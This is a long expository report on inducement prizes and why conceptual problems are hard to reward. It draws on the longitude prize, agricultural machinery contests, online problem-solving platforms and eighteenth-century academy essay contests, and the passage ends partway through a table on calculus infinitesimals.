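# Inducement prizes for unsolved conceptual problems and what they produce

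## What an inducement prize is, and why conceptual problems are hard to reward

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever solves a stated problem. Governments, academies, companies and private donors have offered such prizes for three centuries. In the best-known early case, the British Parliament promised a large sum in 1714 for a way of finding a ship's longitude at sea. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done, with no task set beforehand. Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, screened roughly 2,700 international scientific prizes and found that half of the 99 most prestigious began after 1980.

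According to Kalil's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2006), inducement prizes were used often from the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, then lapsed for a long time before reviving, partly because of the Ansari X Prize. Its sponsors offered $10 million to the first team to send a pilot and two passengers, or the passengers' weight, to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, without government support. A team led by the aerospace designer Burt Rutan won in October 2004.

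That was what Windham's *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* calls a goal-oriented contest, in which the first entrant to reach the stated objective wins the prize. In a best-entry contest, judges reward the best submission of a given period, even if it falls short of the overall objective. Both kinds need a success criterion, the rule judges use to decide whether an entry has solved the problem or earned an award. A partial award is money for progress when nobody has met the full criterion. A retroactive prize rewards work that existed before the sponsor announced the contest, so it is in effect a recognition prize inside an inducement contest.

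### Prizes, grants and patents

A sponsor who wants a problem solved can also pay researchers up front through a grant, or let inventors earn their reward from a patent. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, generally for 20 years in the United States.

| Instrument | Who chooses the problem | Who loses if the work fails | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | The sponsor | Entrants, who fund their own work | After success |
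| Recognition prize | The researcher | The researcher, or whoever funded the work | After the achievement, with no prior promise |
| Grant | Usually the researcher, within the funder's field | Mostly the funder | Before or during the work |
| Patent | The inventor | The inventor | After success, if the invention sells |

With a grant, the funder picks a recipient and an approach, and pays whether or not the approach works. Kalil's example is the X-33, a prototype space vehicle for which NASA gave Lockheed Martin more than $900 million. NASA cancelled the programme over problems with the fuel tanks, and nobody expected the company to return the money. A prize sponsor picks only the goal. When the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 in 1919 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris, conventional wisdom favoured a heavy aircraft with several engines and a large crew. Charles Lindbergh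 won the prize in 1927 by flying the route alone in a single-engine plane.

In exchange for this freedom, entrants finance their own work. They still carry less risk than someone working towards a patent, according to Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*. Someone seeking a patent is uncertain both what the work will cost and what the market will pay for the result. A prize fixes the payment in advance, so the sponsor takes on the risk that the solution is worth less than the prize.

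Brennan and colleagues classify ways of buying innovation partly by how much the buyer knows. A buyer who knows the objective and how to reach it can write a procurement contract. Prizes suit a buyer who knows the objective but has no solution, and research grants suit one who cannot specify the objective. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) likewise describes grants as the most effective way to support early-stage research. A prize for a conceptual problem does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it has the loose objective of a grant but the payment rule of a prize.

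### The entrant's decision

For a would-be entrant the choice comes down to an inequality. Entering makes sense when

*pV + R + E > C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* the prize, *R* the value of any reputation gained, *E* the enjoyment of the work, and *C* its cost, including whatever else the entrant could have done with the time. Brennan and colleagues have a more formal version: the prize, less the expected cost and an allowance for the entrant's dislike of uncertain costs, must exceed the return on the best alternative project. Their version has no *p*, because they treat the prize as guaranteed to the innovator who develops the invention. In a contest with rivals, *p* matters a great deal.

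Prize money alone can be far too little to explain why teams enter. The Ansari X Prize attracted 26 teams, which together spent over $100 million, according to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, an evidence review by Challenge Works, which designs and runs prizes. If every team had an equal chance of winning, the $10 million prize had an expected value of about $385,000 per team, while average spending was nearly $4 million. Publicity, credibility with investors and the prospect of a market afterwards had to make up the difference. Brennan and colleagues doubt that the satisfaction of winning could sustain spending on that scale, but they say it may matter when someone can come up with an idea in their spare time. Conceptual work mostly fits that description, because it mainly takes the entrant's own time, and students and amateurs can try it.

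The difficulty lies in *p*, the chance of winning. Suppose a specialist would have an even chance at a $20,000 prize if the judges always recognised the best entry, and the work would cost her $6,000 in time. Her expected winnings are $10,000, so she enters. If erratic judging cuts her chance to one in eight, her expected winnings drop to $2,500, and she would enter only for reputation or enjoyment. Erratic judging also improves the odds for weak entrants, so an unclear criterion can shift the pool of entrants towards people with less to lose. Losing may also put people off the next contest. In *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the record of a National Academies workshop, Philip Brookins of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods raised that worry and suggested subsidising or reimbursing more of the participants.

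### What makes a problem conceptual

A problem is conceptual if solving it includes working out what would count as a solution. For example, someone who asks whether a machine can think must first work out what thinking is. A problem can be hard without being conceptual. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, but mathematicians knew all along that they were looking for a proof that *xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2.

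Most writers on prizes advise against offering them for conceptual problems. Kalil warns that the victory conditions for fundamental research may be impossible to specify, since nobody can know its outcomes in advance. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, reports widespread agreement that prizes typically cannot support basic research, for the same reason. Brennan and colleagues treat clear conditions as a requirement for any prize, because contestants need to know what they must accomplish and a vague rule invites litigation over who won. Speakers at the National Academies workshop explained that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, begins by asking whether there is a clear goal, and that the European Commission looked for topics that allow verification against objective standards.

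The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it comes from a literature that shows little understanding of how prizes work, so a rule about when to avoid them deserves some caution. Burstein and Murray (2016) argue in *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory* that neither economists nor policy writers have satisfactorily justified the prizes that sponsors actually run, or studied how they operate.

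Sponsors of technology prizes can compensate for incomplete rules by letting the winner keep the patent. Challenge Works summarises a model by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag in which entrants pursue whatever the rules measure and neglect other qualities, such as ease of use. Keeping the patent restores the incentive to work on those qualities, because buyers will pay for them. Sponsors of conceptual work lack this remedy, because a patent covers a particular process or device, as Brennan and colleagues note, and nobody can patent the idea of solving a problem. There is also no market to correct a jury that rewards a bad philosophical argument.

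### Substitutes for a missing criterion

Williams cites an argument she made with the economist Michael Kremer that essentially every way of rewarding innovation leaves someone with discretion after the fact, and that the schemes differ in how much discretion they leave and who holds it. When a conceptual problem has no criterion for success, sponsors have five substitutes.

- They can appoint a jury and let it choose. This works for any question, but everything then hangs on the jurors. The economic historian Zorina Khan told the National Academies workshop that systems in which panels set rewards lack transparency and have no process for correcting errors. Her historical survey *Inventing Prizes* traces some of the drawbacks of such systems to their distance from the market.
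- They can publish the counterexamples that defeat known proposals and pay for a proposal that survives them. The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows even where its human trainers cannot check the answer, took this form. Survival means only that nobody has yet found the fatal case.
- They can declare what they currently believe and pay for arguments that change their minds. The judges can at least observe whether that has happened. A persuasive argument may still be wrong, and a correct one may fail to persuade.
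- They can wait for a profession to accept the result. This brings in far more critics than a jury would, at the cost of delay, and it presupposes a profession with shared standards.
- They can restate the problem so that it can be checked. The Loebner Prize, founded in 1990, replaced the question whether a machine can think with Alan Turing's proposed test, and promised $100,000 for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's. Whether passing would amount to thinking stayed as open as before.

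Restating a problem for a prize can also make the requirements too strict. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a simple test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that clinics in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost less than 25 cents per use, and give results that a health worker with a primary education could interpret after two hours of training. Nobody claimed the money, and Kalil, cited by Williams, blamed the number of requirements.

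The choice of substitute affects who will trust the contest. According to KEI's *Robin Hanson on “Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science”* (2007), a summary of a talk by the economist Robin Hanson, scientists outside the establishment historically favoured prizes as a more objective way to allocate money, while those with established reputations preferred grants, where they had influence. Hanson's *Prizes versus Grants* gives the example of the first British grant system, which repeatedly gave most of its money to the same ten insiders. Jury discretion allows reputation to influence prizes too, unless the judges read entries without names.

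### What a noisy jury can recover

A small model gives a sense of how much imperfect judging costs. Let each entry have a true quality *X*, drawn from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The judges give it a score *S*, on the same scale, which correlates with quality at *r*. If the two are jointly normal,

*X = rS + √(1 − r²) · ε*

where *ε* is noise with an average of zero, independent of the score. The judges pick the entry with the highest score. Since the noise averages zero whichever entry they pick, the expected quality of their choice is *r* times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

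| Entries | Perfect judges (*r* = 1) | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 2.08 | 1.48 |

With 40 entries and *r* = 0.5, the winner is on average about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical entry, which is about as good as the winner a perfect judge would pick from four or five entries. About one time in nine, the winner is worse than the average entry. Recruiting ten times as many entrants helps slightly less than raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.7. One way to raise *r* is to add judges. Averaging the scores of four judges, each with an *r* of 0.5, gives the panel an *r* of about 0.76 if their errors are independent. Judges from the same school of thought make many of the same errors, so averaging their scores raises *r* much less.

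The value of 0.5 is illustrative. Measuring *r* for a real jury would require an independent measure of quality, which conceptual problems lack. The model also holds effort fixed. According to Challenge Works' summary, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani analysed 9,661 software contests and found that additional competitors lowered average performance but raised the chance of one exceptional solution. The second effect outweighed the first on highly uncertain problems, which is mildly encouraging for conceptual contests.

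The formula's other omissions bias its results in different directions. If one entry in a thousand is worth more than all the rest together, a normal distribution understates how much finding it matters. Entrants may write to suit the judges' tastes, which weakens the link between score and quality. A single quality scale also ignores ideas that somebody else can use from entries that fail as solutions, so a sponsor who reads the losing entries may recover more than the formula predicts.

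### Additionality, and four questions for any contest

Even if the judges pick the best entry, a prize may pay for work that would have been done anyway. Additionality is the part of the work that nobody would have done without the prize. In Brennan and colleagues' model, *T* is the probability that the innovator would have taken on the project without a prize. The sponsor's expected gain is proportional to 1 − *T*, so at *T* = 1 a prize is never worth offering. A retroactive prize rewards work already done, for which *T* = 1, so any benefit has to come from the attention the prize attracts or from what the winner does next.

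To judge a prize's effect, Williams asks whether the work would have appeared without the prize, whether it came sooner, and whether it came out better. Her example is the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for a fast and cheap method of sequencing human genomes. Several firms were already investing in better sequencing when the sponsors announced the prize, so even a winning entry would have left the prize's effect in doubt. In conceptual contests the same problem arises more easily, since an entrant can submit an argument that would otherwise have gone into a journal or a blog post.

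Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, assessed a $10 million prize for efficient cars by its objectives, design and performance. Conceptual prizes can mostly be assessed with four simpler questions: how the judges decided, who entered, whether the winners kept working in the field, and whether new ideas appeared. The third is usually the easiest to answer from public records, but winners who stayed in the field might have done so without the prize. The fourth is closest to what a sponsor is paying for, and answering it requires comparing the ideas with what specialists had written before the contest opened.

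## Technical prizes: the longitude reward and the statistical studies

A navigator can find latitude by measuring how high the Sun or a star stands above the horizon. Longitude is harder because it requires knowing the time at a reference point as well as the local time. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so every four minutes of difference between the two times equals one degree of longitude. In the early eighteenth century, sailors had no reliable way of knowing the reference time at sea. The British Parliament passed the Longitude Act in 1714, offering up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea. According to the American Institute of Physics article *Book spotlight* (2025), that was more than 600 years of wages for a skilled tradesman.

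Parliament could state its target as a number, and it set three levels of accuracy. Adam Smith, Esq. (2013), a website about the business of law firms, lists them with their rewards:

| Largest error allowed | Distance at the equator | Equivalent clock error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 60 nautical miles | 4 minutes | £10,000 |
| ⅔ degree | 40 nautical miles | 2 minutes 40 seconds | £15,000 |
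| ½ degree | 30 nautical miles | 2 minutes | £20,000 |

A ship took roughly six weeks to reach the West Indies, so a clock that met the strictest limit could drift by no more than about three seconds a day.

A claimant had to show more than accuracy. The test was a voyage from Great Britain to a West Indian port that the commissioners chose, and they also had to find the method "practicable and useful at sea". The Act did not define "practicable" or "useful". It provided for up to 23 commissioners, but Baker, Dunn and colleagues argue in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (2025) that Parliament never meant them to form a standing committee. They first met as a group in 1737.

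### One watch and the word "practicable"

That meeting concerned John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, who had built a promising sea clock and received money to make a better one. More payments followed, and in 1759 he completed his fourth timekeeper, a large watch that historians call H4.

*The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes two rivals to H4 that also went to sea in the early 1760s. Christopher Irwin designed a chair from which an observer on a moving ship could watch Jupiter's satellites. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer produced tables for the method of lunar distances, which uses the Moon as a clock. The Moon moves about half a degree an hour against the stars. A navigator measures the angle between the Moon and a star, then looks up the time at which an observer at the reference point would see the same angle. An error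 of one minute of arc in the angle puts the longitude out by almost half a degree, so the method needed accurate tables and careful observers.

Harrison's son William took the watch to Jamaica in 1761–62 and to Barbados in 1764. After about seven weeks on the Barbados voyage, its error was roughly 39 seconds. This was accurate enough for the full £20,000 reward, which allowed an error of two minutes. But the commissioners objected that one good watch was not yet a practicable method. Nobody outside Harrison's workshop knew how it worked, and nobody had shown that another maker could build one.

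Parliament took the commissioners' side. Under an Act of 1765, Harrison would receive half the reward once he had explained the watch and the rest only after other makers had produced watches of the same kind. Harrison thought Parliament had changed the terms after he had met them. He also suspected the judges' motives, since the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, a central figure on what people now called the Board of Longitude, had worked on lunar distances himself. Baker and colleagues recount that the Harrisons lobbied and published their case while the Board used legislation to force a resolution.

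Dava Sobel's popular book *Longitude* (1995) persuaded most people that Harrison had been wronged. *Law and Longitude*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, considers how a court might have ruled on the dispute and concludes that the Board's interpretation of the Act was reasonable. The Board could also have argued that a watch that stayed within the limit on only half its voyages would still pass two trials in a row one time in four. But Harrison's complaint had force too, because an inventor who spends decades working towards a published figure needs to know whether reaching it will be enough. The episode supports Williams and Kremer's argument that every reward scheme leaves somebody with discretion afterwards, since Parliament specified the accuracy to a fraction of a degree and the two sides still argued for years over one adjective in the Act.

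Harrison had collected the first £10,000 of the reward by the end of 1765, and Parliament granted him another £8,750 in 1773. Mayer's widow received £3,000 for the lunar tables. The Board also oversaw the *Nautical Almanac*, which spared navigators much of the calculation that lunar distances required. Publication made the lunar method easy to copy, a quality the Board had found lacking in the watch. In this report's terms, most of the money the Board paid out went to partial awards, and the early payments to Harrison worked much like grants.

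### Whether the longitude reward produced more invention

Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers, the precise timekeepers that grew out of work like Harrison's. They argue that the reward attracted key inventors and that the progress payments financed research that private investors might have neglected. The Act did not stop inventors from also taking out patents, and chronometer inventors often did. Burton and Nicholas conclude that the reward and patents complemented each other, and that patents encouraged inventors to disclose how their devices worked.

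Nicholas's *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (2015), the working paper behind the article, is less favorable to the Board. The timing of the Board's progress payments did not systematically affect how many inventors entered the field or how many patents they took out, and patenting increased after the Board was abolished. The article's more favorable result can also be true, since a reward may attract a few important people without changing the totals. But an effect on so few people is hard to distinguish from chance, and Harrison might have built sea clocks without the reward.

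Baker and colleagues find that the Longitude Act stimulated a good deal of activity over the following two decades, but mostly on schemes people had been discussing before 1714, including lunar distances, artificial timekeepers, eclipses and magnetic variation. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) concludes more generally that prizes promote refinements better than revolutions. Refinement was enough for longitude, because the main obstacle was making a known idea work on a ship. The pattern is less encouraging for a sponsor whose problem has no promising approach yet.

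In *Solving the longitude puzzle*, Miotto and Pascali (2025) estimated the chronometer's effects by using differences in its benefits between sea regions, which depended on the local weather. Combining data on climate, ship routes and urbanisation, they argue that the chronometer significantly altered transoceanic routes, and through them the expansion of the British Empire and the location of cities outside Europe. Their estimates concern the value of the device. Estimating the value of the reward would also require knowing how much later the chronometer would have arrived without the reward.

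### Medals and money at the agricultural shows

A single famous case cannot show whether prizes generally work. The best statistical evidence comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) matched records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939 with British patents. The society announced its prizes a year before each show, so the researchers could compare the same type of machinery in years with larger and smaller inducements.

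This comparison could mislead if the society offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly. Between 1856 and 1872, however, it rotated prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. Inventions are unlikely to have followed the same cycle by coincidence, so Brunt and colleagues treat these years as their most reliable evidence. They also separately counted the patents whose owners paid £50 to renew them after three years, reasoning that people renew patents they consider valuable.

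| Change in the announced prizes | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +7% | Less than +1% | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +16% | +23% |

The evidence that money and medals in general affected entries is fairly strong. The gold medal's effect is more doubtful because the society often offered money in the same categories. When Brunt and colleagues account for this, the gold medal no longer has a statistically significant effect on entries over the whole century or on renewed patents. Its effect on all patents falls to 12 percent but remains significant.

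There are other reasons for caution about the patent results. Neither money nor medals had a detectable effect on patents over the full century or from 1853 to 1880. A tendency to offer prizes in fast-moving fields cannot explain the difference between these results and those for the rotation years, since it would have made the results outside the rotation years look better. Brunt and colleagues suggest that rotation helped by giving inventors more time to prepare. That is plausible, but it means the main result depends on 17 years, ten categories of machinery and a small number of gold medals, since the society announced only 16 in all the years for which its prize lists survive. With so few categories, the usual methods also tend to overstate statistical precision.

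Prizes might have produced the extra patents simply by moving inventors from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered in the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed category. The announced prizes had no clear effect on the odds of a change, so the 2011 version of the study rules out this explanation. The abstract of the published article, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas's *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), is more guarded and allows that redirection explains part of the increase.

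Money had only a weak effect, which is the finding most relevant to later contests. The average cash award was about a third of the price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their costs. Doubling the number of cash awards brought 23 percent more entries, but raising their average value did not increase entries. Brunt and colleagues conclude that inventors wanted the society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers. In the entrant's inequality from the previous section, *R* seems to have mattered more than *V*.

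Farmers had good reason to trust that approval. The society's engineers measured the force needed to pull each plough and tested reaping machines on working farms at harvest time. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved model from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. The judges could also reward inventions that nobody had foreseen. The society had announced only 205 silver medals, but the judges gave out 498, adding the rest at the shows. A sponsor of conceptual work could also allow such additional awards, but it would have to establish its judges' credibility without a field trial.

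### Khan's case against prizes

Zorina Khan reached a much less favourable verdict from the records of an older institution, the Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754. In *Prestige and Profit* she matched several thousand of its inducement prizes with patent records and biographical information about the applicants. The society at first disliked patents and refused to give prizes for patented inventions. People with commercially valuable inventions therefore usually patented them and ignored the prizes, which left the society to choose among the rest. It eventually lost faith in its prizes and campaigned for a better patent system instead.

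Khan's evidence and that of Brunt and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The agricultural society let entrants patent the machines they entered, so an inventor with a valuable design had no reason to stay away. The Longitude Act also left inventors free to patent. Khan's data show most clearly that a prize attracts poor entries when good entrants have to give up something better to compete.

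Khan's argument only partly applies to conceptual work. A philosopher or mathematician usually has no patent to give up, and can often publish an essay after submitting it to a contest. A similar problem would arise if a sponsor demanded secrecy or exclusive rights, or if the work took months that a specialist could spend on better-rewarded work. Her more general objection, that panels have no process for correcting their mistakes, applies fully.

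### Who solves a posted problem

Harrison is often cited as proof that open contests find talent in unexpected places. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, begin with him and note that Isaac Newton had expected the solution to longitude to come from astronomy. They tested the idea on 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where outside researchers compete for cash awards, which averaged about $30,000 for these problems. In most cases the firms' own scientists had already tried and failed.

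On average, 241 people read the full description of each problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms judged 49 of the problems (29.5 percent) solved. One firm could not interpret a toxicological finding, even after consulting specialists, until a scientist trained in protein crystallography explained it with methods common in her field. Another problem, on delivering a food-grade polymer, had four different winning solutions. They came from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

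To see whether such cases were typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions and obtained 320 complete responses. Respondents rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). The statistical model first estimated who would submit a solution and then who would win, to correct for people choosing which problems to attempt. Each point further from the entrant's own field raised the chance of winning by 3.3 percent. Women were 23.4 percent more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani connect this with the exclusion of women from the core of many sciences, but also suggest that women may enter only when they are confident of winning.

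These results are suggestive, but only 39 winners answered the survey, seven of them women. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the effect of distance was no longer significant at the usual thresholds. The average respondent placed the problem at 2.9, short of the 4 that marked the boundary of their field, so the survey provides little evidence about complete outsiders. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect the advantage to reverse at greater distances. The firms had also tried many of the obvious approaches before posting a problem, which would favour people who brought a different approach.

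Nearly three quarters of the winners reported that their solution rested partly or wholly on one that they or somebody else had developed earlier. InnoCentive's clients were therefore often paying for existing knowledge to be applied where nobody had thought of using it. This is valuable, and conceptual contests could do it too, for instance by bringing an idea from economics into philosophy, but it is different from producing a new idea.

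### How many entrants to admit

Opening a contest to everyone weakens each entrant's incentive to work hard, because every additional rival lowers the chance of winning. The study of software contests mentioned in the previous section, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani's *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), measured this effect on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions. Entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their programs. The organisers divided each event into "rooms" of up to 20 people, who competed directly with one another on the same problems. Most rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors because some people registered and never turned up, so the differences in number had little to do with the problems.

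Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, across 645 problems. The overall average score was 283. Allowing for differences in skill, each additional competitor lowered a room's average by about five points, so going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 25 points, or 9 percent. The best score in a room fell less than the others, because each additional competitor might also write an exceptional program.

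Which effect prevailed depended on the problem. TopCoder's designers classified problems by the areas of knowledge they drew on, such as geometry or graph theory, and Boudreau and colleagues used the number of areas as a measure of uncertainty. A problem from a single area usually had a standard approach. One about stacking playing cards over the edge of a table attracted 264 submissions, of which 82 percent were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a program and 47 passed the tests. Extra competitors improved the winning result on problems that combined several areas.

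A conceptual problem is at least as uncertain as the basketball problem, which seems to favour admitting everyone, but an extra entrant is useful to a sponsor only if the judges can recognise an exceptional entry. TopCoder's entrants did not know which method would work, but software could check whether a submitted program worked. The calculation in the previous section shows how quickly noisy judging reduces the benefit of extra entrants. The study also covers only a narrow range of contest sizes and about an hour of effort. Someone deciding whether to spend three months on an essay may react more strongly to having many rivals.

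Money again mattered less than a sponsor might expect. Only about a third of these competitions offered cash, and TopCoder's executives noticed little difference in performance when there was a cash prize. Competitors cared about their public ratings, which some employers used in recruitment. As with the agricultural medals, a good rating had value because outsiders trusted the scoring.

### Results that depend on a test

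All three statistical studies come from settings where somebody could test whether an entry worked. The agricultural society had fields and measuring instruments, InnoCentive's clients had laboratories and written criteria, and TopCoder had hundreds of test cases for each problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that a firm can hand a problem to outside solvers only after it has developed definitive criteria for judging a solution. They follow the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon in distinguishing well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, which lack such criteria. Their example of a suitable criterion is longitude to within a specified number of degrees.

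The findings about entry probably apply best to prizes for conceptual problems. Reputation can motivate people, and they can prefer several awards to one large one, without a mechanical test, provided that they respect the judges. The findings about quality apply much less well. InnoCentive's clients judged solutions without knowing who had sent them, and a crystallographer could win a toxicology contest because her explanation could be checked against evidence. A jury reading an unfamiliar argument in metaphysics has no comparable evidence. It has to decide whether the argument is original or merely confused, and its members may disagree about what the question meant.

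## The Berlin Academy's questions on metaphysics and on mathematical infinity

Learned academies in eighteenth-century Europe regularly asked juries to judge arguments that nobody could test. An academy announced a question, a prize and a deadline, usually a year or two away. Entrants put a motto from a classical author at the top of their essays instead of their names. Lifschitz and Urmann (2026) describe the rest of the procedure in *Writing to win the prize*. Each entrant enclosed a separate envelope containing the motto and the entrant's name. After choosing a winner, the jury opened the matching envelope and usually burned the others. The academy then published the winning essay, along with any others that had impressed the jury. The academy's permanent members could not compete.

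Academic prize contests took shape in France, where the Académie française introduced them in 1670. Early entrants mostly had to praise the king or defend the Catholic faith, but by the middle of the eighteenth century academies were asking about science, economics and politics. French academies held more than 2,000 contests between 1670 and 1794, and Lifschitz and Urmann put the number of participants at more than 12,000. With about six entrants per contest, a jury could read every essay closely. In *The Enlightenment in Practice*, Caradonna used archives in Paris and the provinces to show that artisans and peasants entered as well as elite men and women of letters.

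Anonymity helped outsiders but did not make juries neutral. A serious entry needed classical examples and rhetorical conventions that people usually learned through an expensive education. Entrants also tried to guess why an academy had chosen its question, and many wrote what they thought the jury wanted to hear.

The Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin copied the Paris model. According to Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests*, it held annual contests from 1744 and offered a commemorative medal worth 50 ducats. The Academy asked about the origin of language in 1769 and gave the prize to Johann Gottfried Herder in 1771, but this did not close the question. Almost a century later, a learned society banned further papers on the subject in its regulations (Adriaans, 2023, *Notes to Information*).

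### Whether metaphysics can be as certain as mathematics

For the 1763 prize, the Academy asked whether metaphysics could reach the same certainty as geometry, and if not, what kind of certainty it could have. The question also covered the first principles of morality and of natural theology, which tries to establish truths about God by reason alone. Many German philosophers of the time followed Christian Wolff, who had presented philosophy as a chain of deductions from definitions, much as Euclid had done for geometry.

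Moses Mendelssohn defended a moderate version of Wolff's position, arguing that metaphysical proofs could be as certain as geometrical ones but would always be harder to grasp. Readers can look at a figure while following a geometrical proof, but in metaphysics they have only words, whose meanings they must keep recalling. A metaphysician also has to show that something exists, while a geometer can reason about triangles without claiming that there are any. Finally, people care about the conclusion of an argument about God or duty before they hear the proof, so they judge the proof poorly.

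Immanuel Kant thought that mathematics and metaphysics needed different methods. Mathematicians create their concepts by defining them, so a definition can come first and cannot be wrong. Philosophers begin with a concept that people already use but cannot explain. Kant's example was time, which Augustine said he understood until somebody asked him what it was. A philosopher has to collect whatever is certain about such a concept and work towards a definition, which comes near the end of the inquiry if it comes at all. Kant therefore thought that metaphysicians were wrong to start with definitions as geometers do. He concluded that metaphysics could become certain enough to justify conviction, but that nobody had yet written a metaphysics that certain.

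If Kant was right, a sponsor cannot make a philosophical question precise by defining its terms in the announcement, because finding those definitions is most of the work of answering the question.

The Academy gave the prize to Mendelssohn, declared Kant's essay almost as good, and published the two together in 1764. The usual explanation is that several influential members were sympathetic to Wolff, whose tradition Mendelssohn refined and Kant attacked. Presentation probably counted too, since Mendelssohn's essay was polished and Kant had written his quickly to meet the deadline. Because the judging was anonymous, it did not count against Mendelssohn that he was a Jew in a state that restricted Jews' rights. The king later vetoed his membership of the Academy.

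Kant's essay has since mattered more than Mendelssohn's. Its contrast between the mathematician's method and the philosopher's returned in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), one of the most influential works of modern philosophy. The *Critique* also attacked a kind of proof that Mendelssohn had partly relied on, which deduces God's existence from the concept of God. This doesn't make the jury's decision a mistake, because much of the essay's importance comes from what Kant wrote 18 years later, and the judges ranked the two essays that people still read first and second.

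### Rousseau at Dijon and Schopenhauer in Copenhagen

Other juries did better and worse. The Dijon Academy asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had improved morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who was self-taught and little known, answered that it had corrupted them, and he won the prize for 1750. Lifschitz and Urmann report that the win made him famous across Europe almost immediately. The judges were evidently willing to look past their own interests, since they belonged to a learned society and chose an essay that attacked learning. It is less clear that they recognised a good argument, because Rousseau later called the essay the most weakly reasoned of all his works. He entered again at Dijon a few years later with his *Discourse on Inequality*, which philosophers now take much more seriously. The judges didn't finish reading it because it was too long, and they gave the prize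 to an abbé named Talbert, whom hardly anyone reads today.

Arthur Schopenhauer submitted the only answer to a prize question from the Royal Danish Society of Sciences about the foundation of morality, but in 1840 the society refused him the prize. Its judges held that he had misunderstood the question and had not proved his claim that morality rests on compassion. They also objected to his rudeness about distinguished recent philosophers, meaning chiefly Fichte and Hegel. The objections to his argument were a legitimate use of a minimum standard, but his rudeness had no bearing on whether he was right. In 1839, a Norwegian society had given him its prize for an essay on free will. He published the two essays together in 1841 and stated on the title page that the essay on morality had not won the Danish society's prize.

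People remember these cases because the entrants became famous, so the cases are weak evidence of how often juries went wrong. They suggest that juries were better at noticing a striking essay than at assessing its argument. Mathematicians had more exact standards of proof, which should have made a conceptual question easier to judge. The Berlin Academy's 1784 prize question on mathematical infinity tested whether it did.

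### A true result from a contradictory assumption

Calculus finds rates of change, such as the speed of a falling stone at a given instant. Suppose that *y = x²*. To find how fast *y* changes, increase *x* by a small amount *h* and divide the change in *y* by the change in *x*:

*((x + h)² − x²) / h = (2xh + h²) / h = 2x + h*

Setting *h* to zero leaves *2x*, so the rate of change at *x* = 3 is 6. This is consistent with the ratios for small *h*, which are 6.1 when *h* is 0.1 and 6.001 when *h* is 0.001.

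The two steps make opposite assumptions, since dividing by *h* requires that it not be zero and dropping it at the end requires that it be zero. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley made this objection in 1734, in a pamphlet aimed at mathematicians who thought religion unreasonable. Grabiner (1983) argues in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* that no eighteenth-century mathematician gave him a fully adequate answer. Few felt much need to, because calculus had solved the equations of motion for the solar system and its users rarely made errors. This was partly because the functions they took from physics were well behaved.

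Mathematicians had several ways of describing what *h* was. Domingues (2007) sets out the main positions of the period in *The Calculus According to S. F. Lacroix (1765-1843)*, a study of a leading textbook writer. The example of *x²* can illustrate them.

| Approach | Associated with | How to get from *2x + h* to *2x* | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimals | Leibniz; Bézout's textbooks | *h* is infinitely small, so ignore it beside *2x* | Nobody could say what an infinitely small quantity was |
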